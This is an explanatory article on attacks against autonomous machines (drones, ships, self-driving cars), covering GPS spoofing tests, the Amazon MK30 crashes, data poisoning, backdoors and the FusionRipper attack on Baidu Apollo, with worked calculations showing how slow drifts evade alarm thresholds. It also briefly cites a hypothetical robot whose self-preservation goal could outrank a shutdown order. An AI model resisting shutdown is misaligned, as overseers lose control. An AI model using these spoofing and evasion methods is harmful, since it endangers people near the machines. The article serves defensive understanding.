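# How autonomy creates new ways to attack machines: spoofed sensors, deliberate mis-training and hidden modes in cars, drones, ships and robots

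## How autonomy opens new ways to attack a machine

An autonomous cyber-physical system is a machine whose software reads sensors, chooses actions and moves physical parts with little or no human approval of each action. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, self-steering ships and many factory robots. These machines have the security problems of every networked computer, such as stolen passwords and unpatched programs, but autonomy adds others. An attacker can target what the machine senses, what it has learned, or behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen moment. A successful attack makes heavy machinery move where it should not.

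Security engineers call all the points where an attacker can influence a system its *attack surface*. Autonomy enlarges that surface, which is easiest to see by following one machine through its work.

### One delivery drone, step by step

Amazon's Prime Air service uses the MK30 drone to deliver packages to American homes. The drone takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane, drops a package of up to five pounds from about 13 feet and flies home, with no pilot steering it. It weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms), according to an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025). Like other autonomous machines, it senses, estimates, decides and acts in a loop that repeats many times a second.

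In the sensing step, the drone takes measurements with cameras and a lidar, an instrument that finds the drone's height by bouncing laser light off the ground. An attacker can interfere with this step physically, using a light source, a radio transmitter or an object in the camera's view to put a false measurement into the machine without logging in to anything.

Next, the software merges the readings into a *state estimate*, its running best guess of the machine's position, speed and surroundings. Combining readings from several sensors is called *sensor fusion*, and the software weights each sensor by its assumed reliability. Suppose a drone hovers at 66 metres, and its software gives the lidar nine-tenths of the weight and an air-pressure altimeter one-tenth. If the lidar wrongly reads zero, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 66 = 6.6 metres. That is almost 60 metres too low, even though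 the altimeter is accurate. An attacker who knows the weights will therefore target the sensor that the designers trusted most.

To decide, the machine compares the estimate with the goal and picks an action, such as climbing, turning, releasing the package or switching off the motors. Some of this logic is fixed rules, and some may come from training. An attacker can tamper with the stored mission or the channel that delivers software updates. More simply, the attacker can create the conditions that trigger a rule.

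In the acting stage, the machine turns its motors. An attacker targeting this stage needs access to the internal wiring or network that carries commands to the motors, which makes it the most conventional of the four entry points. But the movement also changes what the sensors read next, and the loop begins again.

*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), a review of 237 papers on attacks and defences, centres on the coupling between a system's stages. Each stage passes its output straight to the next with hardly any human oversight, so an error in perception can pass through planning and into control, sometimes growing on the way.

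Two Amazon MK30 drones crashed on 16 December 2024 because of false sensor readings, with no attacker involved. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story that draws on NTSB documents, the first drone had dropped its package at a dummy house on a test range in Oregon and was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet. The lidar readings had indicated that the drones were on the ground, where switching off the motors would have been correct.

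Accounts differ on what caused the lidar's false reading. Bloomberg reported that a software update had made the sensors easier for rain to mislead, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the final NTSB report records no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Nobody disputes that the false altitude reading led the drone to cut power.

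The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs under its body that pushed in on contact with the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a faulty lidar could not have stopped the motors in mid-air by itself. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Unlike the weighted average above, a two-out-of-three vote requires an attacker to falsify two sensors. At least one of them must be a prong, which moves only when something pushes it.

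### Software flaws, and three routes that do not need one

The December crashes belong to the most familiar category, ordinary software flaws, in which a program does something its programmers did not intend and a patch repairs it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Amazon's updates, including changes to the altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025, and the drones resumed flying. To exploit such a flaw, an attacker has to find it and then reach the program, over a network or with an input that triggers the flaw, before the operator installs the fix.

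*Spoofing*, by contrast, means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. *Jamming* is cruder and drowns the signal in noise, so the receiver gets nothing usable. If a false signal had made a drone's lidar read zero at 217 feet, the motors would have stopped just as they did in Oregon, even with flawless code. The attacker must be within range of the sensor and have equipment that imitates the true signal well enough, but needs no password or access to the software. There is also no faulty code to patch. The maker can add another sensor or a plausibility check, which helps, but only by making the signal harder to fake. A check strict enough to reject every false signal will also reject some true readings, and a drone that ignores its true altitude is no safer than a spoofed one.

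A related attack uses an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has altered so that a trained model misreads it. The camera accurately records a road sign with stickers on it, but the neural network misinterprets the picture. The attacker only needs to put the altered object where the camera will see it. The maker can retrain the network on examples of the attack, though Lopez Pellicer and colleagues found that such training generalises poorly to attacks that it did not include.

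With *mis-training*, or *poisoning*, the fault lies in the learned parameters. A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, written together as θ. Training picks the θ that gives the smallest total error over a collection of examples, each made up of an input x and the desired output y:

θ* = argmin Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network and L measures how far its output is from the desired one. An attacker can change the resulting θ by altering some of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), without modifying the training program, which still runs as designed.

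To poison a model, an attacker needs access to the training data or to the place where the training happens. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on autonomous control of small nuclear reactors, treats both as obvious targets. Research teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University worked from six attack scenarios, including poisoning, and each team succeeded in subverting a machine-learning implementation. The teams attacked models in a laboratory, not a working reactor.

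An attacker has to do even less when a machine keeps learning while in use. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, pointed out that such a machine adjusts its estimates of how likely things are and how bad outcomes would be. An adversary could therefore "mis-train" it just by exposing it to misleading circumstances.

Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a delivery drone's detector picks up 90 per cent of overhead wires but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of yards without one, and the drone has learned that one yard in ten has a wire. The probability that an alarm indicates a real wire is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent. Now suppose an attacker orders many deliveries to yards without wires, until the learned figure drops to one in a hundred. The drone's estimate after an alarm then falls to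 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent. If the drone breaks off only when the probability exceeds 20 per cent, it will ignore the alarm and fly into the wire, even though its detector and code are unchanged.

To undo this, the operator would have to notice that the learned figure is wrong, work out which deliveries made it wrong and retrain without them. Testing is a weak safeguard. The Defense Science Board judged that nobody can exhaustively test software that learns, because its behaviour changes with experience and there is no single known correct answer to test against. Sharing learned data between copies of a program would also spread poisoned data, though the Board saw a benefit in sharing because more data usually improves performance.

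The last kind of attack uses a *hidden mode*, which is behaviour that somebody has built into a system's code or learned parameters and that appears only under a condition its users do not know about. A hidden mode planted in a trained model is called a *backdoor*, and whatever switches it on (an object, a word, a place, a sequence of events) is called the *trigger*. The attacker generally needs access before delivery, as a programmer, a parts supplier, the firm that trained the model or someone with access to its training data. After delivery, the attacker only has to produce the trigger or wait for it to occur.

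Ordinary testing will almost never reveal a hidden mode with a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger requires four independent conditions, each of which holds in one test flight out of a hundred, all four will hold together in one flight out of a hundred million. A programme of a million test flights would then have about a 1 per cent chance of setting it off. A patch can remove a hidden mode that somebody has found, but nobody has a reason to look for one in a machine that has passed its tests. The hidden mode may even have arrived in a patch, if the party that planted it also supplies the updates.

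An attacker can combine these routes, for example by poisoning training data to plant a backdoor and later triggering it through the machine's camera.

### Faults in choosing what to do

An autonomous machine is useful because it can work out what to do next in a situation that nobody foresaw. It has too many options and too little time to examine them all, so it relies on shortcuts that give good-enough answers. In *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, Atkinson (2015) conjectured that these shortcuts are a principal source of faults that other kinds of automation do not have, and that an adversary might cause such faults deliberately.

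An attacker could also exploit the way a machine divides its attention. A machine that can set itself new goals must watch for events that call for them, and each such event takes computing power from something else. Somebody who fills a drone's landing area with moving objects might keep its planner too busy to deal with a more serious hazard. Conflicts between goals can be exploited too. No planner can guarantee, in a practical amount of time, that it will catch every conflict among its goals, so it checks the likely ones, and an adversary would set up an unlikely one. Atkinson also imagined a rescue or battlefield robot with a built-in goal of self-preservation, which in some circumstances could outrank an order to shut down. He worried about corrupted beliefs as well, because what a system learns from examples depends on their order and frequency, and on which came last.

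The paper is limited as evidence because it contains no experiment. Its author says it grew out of a bit of fun with fictional robots run amok, especially HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and some of the faults it lists belong to machines that did not exist in 2015. But the question it raises about what "fail safe" means once somebody has subverted the system is still relevant.

The Defense Science Board reached the same conclusion a year later from an engineering perspective. It observed that some vulnerabilities come from poor design, some from an intruder who had brief access, and some from the requirements themselves. Its examples of the last kind were fail-safe and return-to-base modes, which an adversary could exploit.

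The MK30 has a mode of this sort, which Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. According to FLYING, the drone switches to vertical flight when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or in rare cases when several systems fail, then scans for a clear spot and lands. The Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable* quotes Amazon comparing this to an airliner diverting because of a change in the weather. But an airliner has a crew who can look out of the window and call the tower. Someone who could fake an obstacle for the drone, or put a real one in its way, might choose when and roughly where it lands. The attack wouldn't need a programming error, and removing the mode would make the drone more dangerous in ordinary use.

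In 2016 the Board wrote that fielded autonomous systems "do not yet face a motivated adversary". It proposed checks on sensor inputs, among other remedies, for when they did. Navigation systems, at least, now face such an adversary. In 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, apparently after false satellite signals gave it the wrong position.

### Why physical control raises the stakes

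When thieves copy a company's files, the company can change its passwords and restore its records. The loss may be serious, but it rarely kills anyone immediately. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that, for the military, stolen secrets are regrettable but seldom as damaging as a key autonomous system that does not operate when and as directed.

The most obvious difference is speed. The MK30 flies at about 67 miles an hour (108 km/h), and at that speed a drone or a car covers 30 metres a second. In the first of the two Oregon crashes, the drone had 66 metres to fall. Without air resistance, that takes √(2 × 66 / 9.8), or 3.7 seconds. In that time, a supervisor at a screen would have had to notice that the motors had stopped, understand why and restart them. The Board called it well documented that people fail when they are busy with another task and must suddenly take over from an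 automatic system and diagnose a complex problem.

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. A car can brake to a standstill, which is often but not always safe, and many robot arms can freeze where they are. Switching off a drone's motors is the safest option on the landing pad but the worst at 217 feet. The kind of emergency stop that engineers rely on in other machines would therefore cause the crash an attacker wants, and restoring a backup would not undo the damage.

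Amazon's MK30 drones with the same software tend to respond in the same way to the same situation. In Oregon, two of them failed four minutes apart. In October 2025, two more hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other, which the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association took as a sign of a systemic problem. An attacker who can mislead one copy can probably mislead them all. Amazon's drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day, by the company's count in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The same uniformity also helps the defender, because one good correction repairs every copy.

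The crane collisions also show how little a bystander can do. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the first drone's flight track ends about 150 feet short of the crane, or a second and a half away at cruising speed. A construction worker at the site felt the impact and was still looking into it when the second drone struck.

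### What autonomy takes away from an attacker

None of this proves that an autonomous machine is more dangerous than one with a person at the controls. People get tired, drink, and look at their phones. The Defense Science Board listed all these vulnerabilities and still concluded that the Department of Defense should speed up its use of autonomy, because it keeps soldiers out of danger and can make urgent decisions faster and better. A fair comparison would weigh the accidents that automation prevents against the attacks it makes possible, but only the accidents are easy to estimate from experience. Thousands of uneventful flights a day are good evidence about ordinary conditions but poor evidence about attacks, because attackers look for the conditions in which a machine fails.

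Autonomy prevents some established attacks by removing the human operator or the radio link they rely on. An enemy can bribe an operator or threaten the operator's family, but can't do either to an onboard computer. A remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link, and jamming that link may be enough to defeat it, which is why armies now want drones that can guide themselves when the link is lost.

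Researchers also disagree about how well attacks through the physical world work, if they work at all. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list digital attacks with rates of 95 per cent and more, but those figures come from testing a model alone on image files that the attacker has edited directly. They also cite work from 2017 in which altered stop signs misled a network at certain distances and angles but did not reliably fool object detectors as the view changed. They reply that those experiments used simple printed signs and that later attacks cope better with changes of viewpoint. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a moving car sees a sign many times on its approach. A network that misreads the sign in one frame may read it correctly in the next twenty, in which case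 the car will still stop.

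## False satellite signals that mislead drones and ships

Most drones and ships find their position from satellites, using civil signals that are faint and can be imitated. The best-known system is the American Global Positioning System (GPS). The European Union's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work in much the same way.

### How a receiver computes its position

Every satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time at which the signal left. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. From a height of 20,000 kilometres the trip takes about 0.067 seconds. Three such distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect. It isn't, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown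 and uses a fourth satellite:

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − p| + c·b, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ is that satellite's position, p is the receiver's position (three coordinates), c is the speed of light and b is the clock error.

These equations do not depend on where the signals came from. If a transmitter on a hilltop sends four signals in the right format, each with a suitable delay, the receiver solves the equations as usual and gets the position the sender chose.

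Real satellite signals offer little protection against false ones. They travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive so weak that a nearby transmitter easily overpowers them, according to Hunt's CNN report, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. Military GPS signals are designed to be unpredictable. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, describes civil signals as unencrypted, with no proof of origin and a publicly documented format.

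Jamming exploits the same weakness but leaves the receiver with no position, which a crew or a program can notice, though they don't always. In June 1995 the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position using only compass heading and speed through the water. Nobody on the bridge noticed the switch. The ship strayed 31 kilometres off its track, the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, and the liner ran aground near Nantucket.

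Afterwards, as Bhatti and Humphreys recount, bridge systems showed a lost signal more clearly, and a second GPS receiver became standard. Neither change helps against spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still has a signal, so no lost-signal warning appears, and the second receiver computes the same false position as the first.

### The Texas drone test of 2012

In December 2011 Iran captured an American surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it fly home by GPS, and had then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys called this claim highly questionable in *Drone Hack* (2012), because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts conjectured that Iran had jammed the military signals too and that the drone had then switched to civil ones.

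The three researchers, from the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to know how hard it would be to capture a drone that used civil GPS from the start. They tested this on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was their own unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long, of a type that police forces used. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground while the team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away.

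The counterfeit signals reached the drone's antenna aligned with the real ones but stronger, so the receiver followed them without interruption. The team then made the reported position drift. When the drone seemed to be rising, its autopilot corrected by descending. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (WNCG, 2012), an account from the university's wireless research group, says that a safety pilot took manual control just before the drone hit the ground. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), a later journal article, instead describes navigation errors that "cause the UAV to crash". The two accounts may refer to different runs, or the article may mean the crash that the pilot averted.

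False GPS signals forced the Hornet Mini down in the last three demonstrations, even though the drone measured its height with an altimeter and did not use the height that GPS reported. Its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height between altimeter readings, so a false speed was enough to make the drone descend. A designer therefore has to trace every path by which a false reading can reach an estimate, as well as check which sensor measures the quantity directly.

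The test demonstrated only short-term control, which falls well short of stealing a drone. Shepard and colleagues noted that to steer a drone to a chosen place, an attacker must constantly know its true location to within metres, predict how its autopilot will respond and work out where it was trying to go. They thought it would be easy to cause a crash but difficult to control the drone precisely. They also estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a comparable transmitter from scratch with a year's work.

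### Why a slow drift raises no alarm

An obvious defence is to reject any satellite position that is too far from the one the machine predicted. A simple calculation shows how a patient attacker can get past this check.

Suppose a hovering drone receives a satellite position every second. Its software compares each new position with its current estimate, moves the estimate 20% of the way towards the new position, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 10 metres. If an attacker suddenly shifts the reported position by 600 metres, the software rejects it at once.

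Now suppose the attacker adds one metre of false offset every second instead. Each second the discrepancy grows by the new metre and shrinks by a fifth of its previous value:

dₖ₊₁ = 0.8 dₖ + 1

It stops growing when the fifth that the software removes equals the metre that the attacker adds, which happens at 5 metres.

| Time | False offset | Discrepancy | Error in the estimate after the update |
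|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 m | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| 5 seconds | 5 m | 3.4 m | 2.3 m |
| 20 seconds | 20 m | 4.9 m | 16 m |
| 1 minute | 60 m | 5.0 m | 56 m |
| 10 minutes | 600 m | 5.0 m | 596 m |

The alarm never sounds, yet after ten minutes the estimate is almost 600 metres wrong. The check limits how fast the attacker can shift the estimate (up to 2 metres per second here) but not how far. Lowering the alarm threshold to 4 metres would catch this drift in the eighth second, but the attacker could avoid detection by slowing the drift to 0.8 metres per second. A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms.

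The model leaves out several things, some of which favour the defender. Ordinary errors roughly cancel out, but this discrepancy points the same way for ten minutes, so a test that added up past discrepancies would detect it. A real drone also has motion sensors that show whether it has moved. The attacker must also first take over the receiver without causing a jump, which the model assumes. But many real filters estimate velocity as well as position, and they can treat a steady false drift as real movement, which shrinks the discrepancy further.

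Adding up discrepancies between GPS and dead reckoning is much less useful for detecting spoofing at sea, because discrepancies unrelated to spoofing often point the same way for hours. A ship's compass measures its heading and its speed log measures its speed through the water, but neither detects the movement of the water itself. When dead reckoning and GPS slowly diverge, the usual explanation is a current.

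### The yacht test of 2013

In June 2013 Bhatti and Humphreys used that ambiguity to steer the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, with its captain's cooperation. The yacht was about 30 miles off southern Italy, according to MarineLink's *GPS Spoofing and the Potential Perils to Ships at Sea*. The transmitter was on the upper deck near the stern and sent false signals forward to the GPS antennas above the bridge. Because the signals travelled a few tens of metres at most, the test provides little evidence of how hard it would be to do the same from another vessel.

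The captain had to keep the yacht's displayed position within 200 metres of a planned line. The researchers first made the false position drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The captain steered back towards the line on the screen, which took the yacht away from the real line. At the yacht's assumed speed of 15 knots (7.7 metres per second), cancelling this drift takes a heading change of less than four degrees, the same as a one-knot current would require, and moves the yacht 200 metres off its line in under seven minutes. The researchers then raised the drift to 2 metres per second until the yacht was 700 metres off, and finally let it run parallel to its intended track.

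The captain and crew knew the test was coming but, with no land in sight, could not detect the changes of course, according to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*.

Afterwards the researchers ran the recorded data through their own detector, which compared GPS with dead reckoning every 250 seconds. They tried five starting times for these checks. The detector never caught the slow stage before the yacht had left its 200-metre corridor, but it caught the faster stage before the 700-metre mark with four of the five starting times. The yacht's speed log was broken, so the detector used an assumed constant speed, which may have made it somewhat less reliable than on a fully working ship.

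Tuning the detector doesn't solve the problem of slow deception. The false drift between frequent tests is too small to look suspicious, but if tests are rare, the attacker may finish before the next one. In a theoretical analysis of a ship that must stay within 3 kilometres of its line, with one false alarm a month, the best interval between tests was about 100 minutes. Even then, the worst kind of drift had a 67 per cent chance of taking the ship past its limit undetected. The chance rose above 90 per cent with a limit of 400 metres or less, as in a harbour approach, and fell almost to zero with a limit of 7 kilometres or more. Slow deception is therefore mainly a danger near rocks, shoals and other traffic, where there is also more to check the position against.

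### Interference on real shipping routes

When Bhatti and Humphreys described the yacht test, they knew of no confirmed malicious GPS spoofing. Such spoofing has since become routine in armed conflict.

The 75,000-ton *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, attributes the grounding to spoofing. It relies on trade reports, several of which call spoofing suspected or likely, so the cause is less certain than the paper suggests. The evidence that false signals were present is much stronger. Before the grounding, the ship's reported position jumped from its real route onto a perfectly straight line. In January 2025, other ships had reported false positions along the same latitude, identical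 to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. One was the bulk carrier *Charmous*, and at least 11 vessels within 50 kilometres of it showed the same displacement at overlapping times.

The researchers found this pattern in broadcasts from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system ships use to report their identity, position and speed. Since the positions come from each ship's GPS receiver, a spoofed ship broadcasts a false position. The study covers more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. The researchers looked for impossible reports: speeds above 60 knots, positions on land, or jumps of more than 5 kilometres from the predicted track. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports over half an hour were impossible. They then kept only places where several ships had such episodes at the same time,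 because a broken transmitter or a dishonest captain affects one ship at a time.

This left 31 hot spots, and Raymaker and colleagues see strong evidence of spoofing in 22. Outside reports of spoofing support 13 of these. For the other nine, the only evidence is the shape and timing of the false tracks. One of the nine is an episode in the Gulf of Mexico on 31 December 2024, in which almost 200 vessels appeared to jump at once. Nobody had a trustworthy record of the true positions to compare with, but the method seems to raise few false alarms. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, it never flagged more than 1 per cent of vessels.

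The study is more likely to miss spoofing, because it does not count an offset of less than 5 kilometres as a jump. It would not have detected the yacht test, which ended 700 metres off course. It measures crude spoofing over a wide area, often not aimed at any ship. For instance, dozens of vessels near Gaza appeared to be at an airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations of the fighting. The researchers suspect this was a side effect of air defence, though ship reports cannot reveal who was transmitting or why.

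The Strait of Hormuz was already one of the hot spots for interference a year before war broke out there. On 28 February 2026, within 24 hours of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the waters of Iran, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to figures Hunt cites from Windward, a maritime intelligence firm. Some ships appeared to be at airports, and others at a nuclear power plant. Windward's count includes jamming as well as spoofing, so not all of those ships necessarily had false positions. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and 3 March, in 1,735 events that typically lasted three to four hours. Armed forces were using the interference against drones and missiles, not merchant ships.

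### When nobody is aboard

All of these ships had crews. A navigator who sees the ship plotted on a runway knows that the screen is wrong and can navigate by radar, landmarks or the stars instead, though Hunt reports that younger mariners often have less practice with these methods. Raymaker and colleagues call mariners' skill and vigilance the last line of defence, but it failed on the *MSC Antonia* and the *Royal Majesty*.

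On a ship without a crew, software has to do this work. It can easily reject a false position that puts the ship at an airport, but it then has the harder task of navigating without satellite signals, perhaps for four hours in a crowded strait, using a radar picture that a person would normally interpret. A supervisor ashore could help, but the position on their screen would come from the same spoofed receiver, and the link carrying the ship's radar and camera pictures might also be jammed. Bhatti and Humphreys noted that designers of unmanned surface vessels usually assumed that satellite signals would be available and trustworthy.

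Removing the crew probably makes less difference against a slow drift, which the yacht's crew missed even though they were expecting it. A program that compared radar echoes with the chart every few seconds might do better. Crews help most against crude, wide-area interference, which accounts for nearly all known cases, so uncrewed ships will need a substitute for that help first.

A small drone is worse off than a ship, which can often slow down or anchor while someone works out where it is. The drone has only minutes of battery left and needs an estimate of its position even to hover in place.

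### Defences and their limits

One remedy is to add a digital signature to the data that each satellite broadcasts, as Galileo now does through a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from the European Union's space programme agency (EUSPA), explains that the receiver checks the signature with a public key and needs no secret of its own. Many receivers need only new software to use the service, according to the European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing*.

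OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025 after four years of test broadcasts, and the devices that record truck drivers' hours in the EU already use it (Inside GNSS, *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA*). A year later, manufacturers around the world were building it into commercial receivers, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Safety-critical uses are taking longer, and Inside GNSS reported in early 2026 that the authorities were still aligning the certification rules.

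The signature proves that the message came from Galileo, but the receiver computes its position from the message's arrival time. An attacker can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it slightly late. The signature remains valid, and a delay of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres to the measured distance to the satellite. So EUSPA promises only a better chance of detecting spoofing "at data level". OSNMA receivers also need a trusted clock when they start up, but it only has to be accurate to five minutes, according to *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* from IALA, the international body for marine navigation aids. That is accurate enough to stop an attacker from forging messages with keys that have since become public, but far too coarse to reveal a delay of a millionth of a second.

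The EU is preparing a second service to protect the ranging signal, the part whose arrival time the receiver measures. Encryption will make that signal unpredictable, so an attacker cannot generate a copy in advance. Internal testing began on 3 December 2025, and the whole constellation is due to carry the encrypted signal by the end of 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). An attacker could still, in principle, relay the real signal with a delay, but this would be harder to do unnoticed.

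Signatures also help only if the receiver's software requires them. Civil GPS signals are still generally unauthenticated, and many receivers combine GPS with Galileo. If such a receiver falls back on unsigned GPS whenever it loses Galileo, an attacker can jam Galileo and imitate GPS. Some experts conjectured that Iran used a similar method in 2011.

Another defence checks the direction the signals come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas counterfeit signals from a single transmitter all arrive from one direction. A receiver with two antennas can detect the difference by comparing how each signal reaches the two antennas. Bhatti and Humphreys thought this especially promising for ships, which have more room for the equipment than small drones and whose owners can more easily bear the cost. The method is weaker against several transmitters in different places, and Raymaker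 and colleagues cite research on such distributed spoofing.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, so a radio transmitter cannot spoof them. They are good at exposing sudden jumps in the satellite position. But software calculates position by adding up their readings, and small errors add up too. A constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, becomes ½ × 0.001 × 600² = 180 metres after ten minutes. An attacker can hide a slow drift inside that uncertainty. The Texas team captured the Hornet Mini even though it carried inertial sensors, a magnetometer and an altimeter, because how much extra sensors help depends on how much weight the software gives them.

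Other radio signals could provide an independent position. Loran-C, a network of powerful ground transmitters, was the only widespread radio backup until the US Coast Guard abandoned it in 2010. The British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve an upgraded version, eLoran, for the navigation systems of commercial ships, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. To mislead a ship that used both systems, an attacker would have to falsify two very different kinds of signal consistently. But eLoran helps only where there are stations, and a ship needs another receiver to use it. Some military drones avoid spoofing by not using satellite navigation at all.

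Even a machine that detects every false signal needs a way to respond. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues recommended requiring non-recreational civil drones over 18 pounds to withstand or detect four standard spoofing attacks, and pairing detection with a way to fly without GPS. Amazon's MK30 would be well above that weight limit. Without such a fallback, even a crude, detectable forgery could force it into an emergency landing, just as a faked obstacle might.

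## False readings in self-driving cars with several sensors

A small drone may have little else to navigate by when its satellite position is unreliable, but a self-driving car usually has laser scanners, cameras and motion sensors as well as a satellite receiver. Combining sensors defeats many simple attacks, and people who play down spoofing are mostly right that nobody can fool all of them at once. But an attacker may not need to, because at some moments the car relies almost entirely on one sensor.

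### How a car combines its sensors

A self-driving car has to determine its position on a map and detect what is around it. It usually combines three sources to find its position. A satellite receiver gives a position directly. A lidar measures the distance to many points around the car, and software finds the position by matching those points to a stored map. Inertial sensors fill the gaps between the other readings. In Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, the satellite position arrives once a second, the lidar position five times a second and the inertial readings 200 times a second.

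Self-driving cars use cameras mainly to recognise vehicles, people and signs, and lidar also plays a large part in this. Separate software works out the car's position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) points out that only the positioning software checks whether the car is leaving the road. A car that detects every obstacle can therefore still drive off the road if its estimate of its position is wrong.

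Most designs merge the positions with a Kalman filter, which updates the weights as each source becomes more or less certain. With two sources, each gets a weight of one divided by its variance, which is the square of its typical error σ:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the satellite position has a typical error of 1 metre and the lidar position 0.1 metre, their weights are 1 and 100. The satellite position counts for 1/101 of the result, so a false offset of 10 metres moves the estimate by about 0.1 metre. If heavy rain, or a street that has changed since the map was made, raises the lidar error to 2 metres, the weights become 1 and 0.25. The satellite position then counts for 80 per cent of the result, and the same false offset moves the estimate by 8 metres.

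Real filters also reject sudden jumps, as the hovering drone's software did. A common test discards a reading if the gap between it and the current estimate is more than 1.96 times its typical size, which here is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A sudden 10-metre offset would fail this test in both cases, but a poor lidar reading makes the test more lenient:

| | Lidar error 0.1 m | Lidar error 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the satellite position | 1% | 80% |
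| Largest false offset that passes the test | 2.0 m | 4.4 m |
| Shift in the estimate from that offset | 0.02 m | 3.5 m |

The largest position error that one false reading can cause without being rejected grows from 2 centimetres to 3.5 metres, even though the attacker uses the same equipment and the satellite receiver is no less accurate than before.

### An attack that waits for a weak moment

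Shen and colleagues built an attack called FusionRipper around such moments. Their main target was Apollo's positioning software, which Baidu used in self-driving taxis in China. The software's error was normally about 5 centimetres.

The researchers first calculated the largest error that false satellite positions could cause in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California. In 76 per cent of the stretches, even the best-chosen false positions could not shift the car's estimate of its position by 0.9 metres, enough to put a car off a local road. But in 14 per cent, the error grew exponentially and exceeded 2 metres. On an artificial recording without sensor noise, it never exceeded 8 centimetres.

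Those stretches tended to come when the filter's own estimate was uncertain or the lidar position was unusually so. The filter then gave the satellite position more weight, and the estimate moved towards the false one. Eventually the true lidar position lay so far from the estimate that the filter's test for false readings began rejecting it. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

An attacker in a following car cannot observe the filter directly but can watch how the victim's car moves. FusionRipper starts with a small, constant sideways offset, which the filter normally absorbs. If the victim's car starts to drift in its lane, the filter is probably in a weak period, and the attack quickly increases the offset. The car steers to correct an error that does not exist, as the captain of the *White Rose of Drachs* did.

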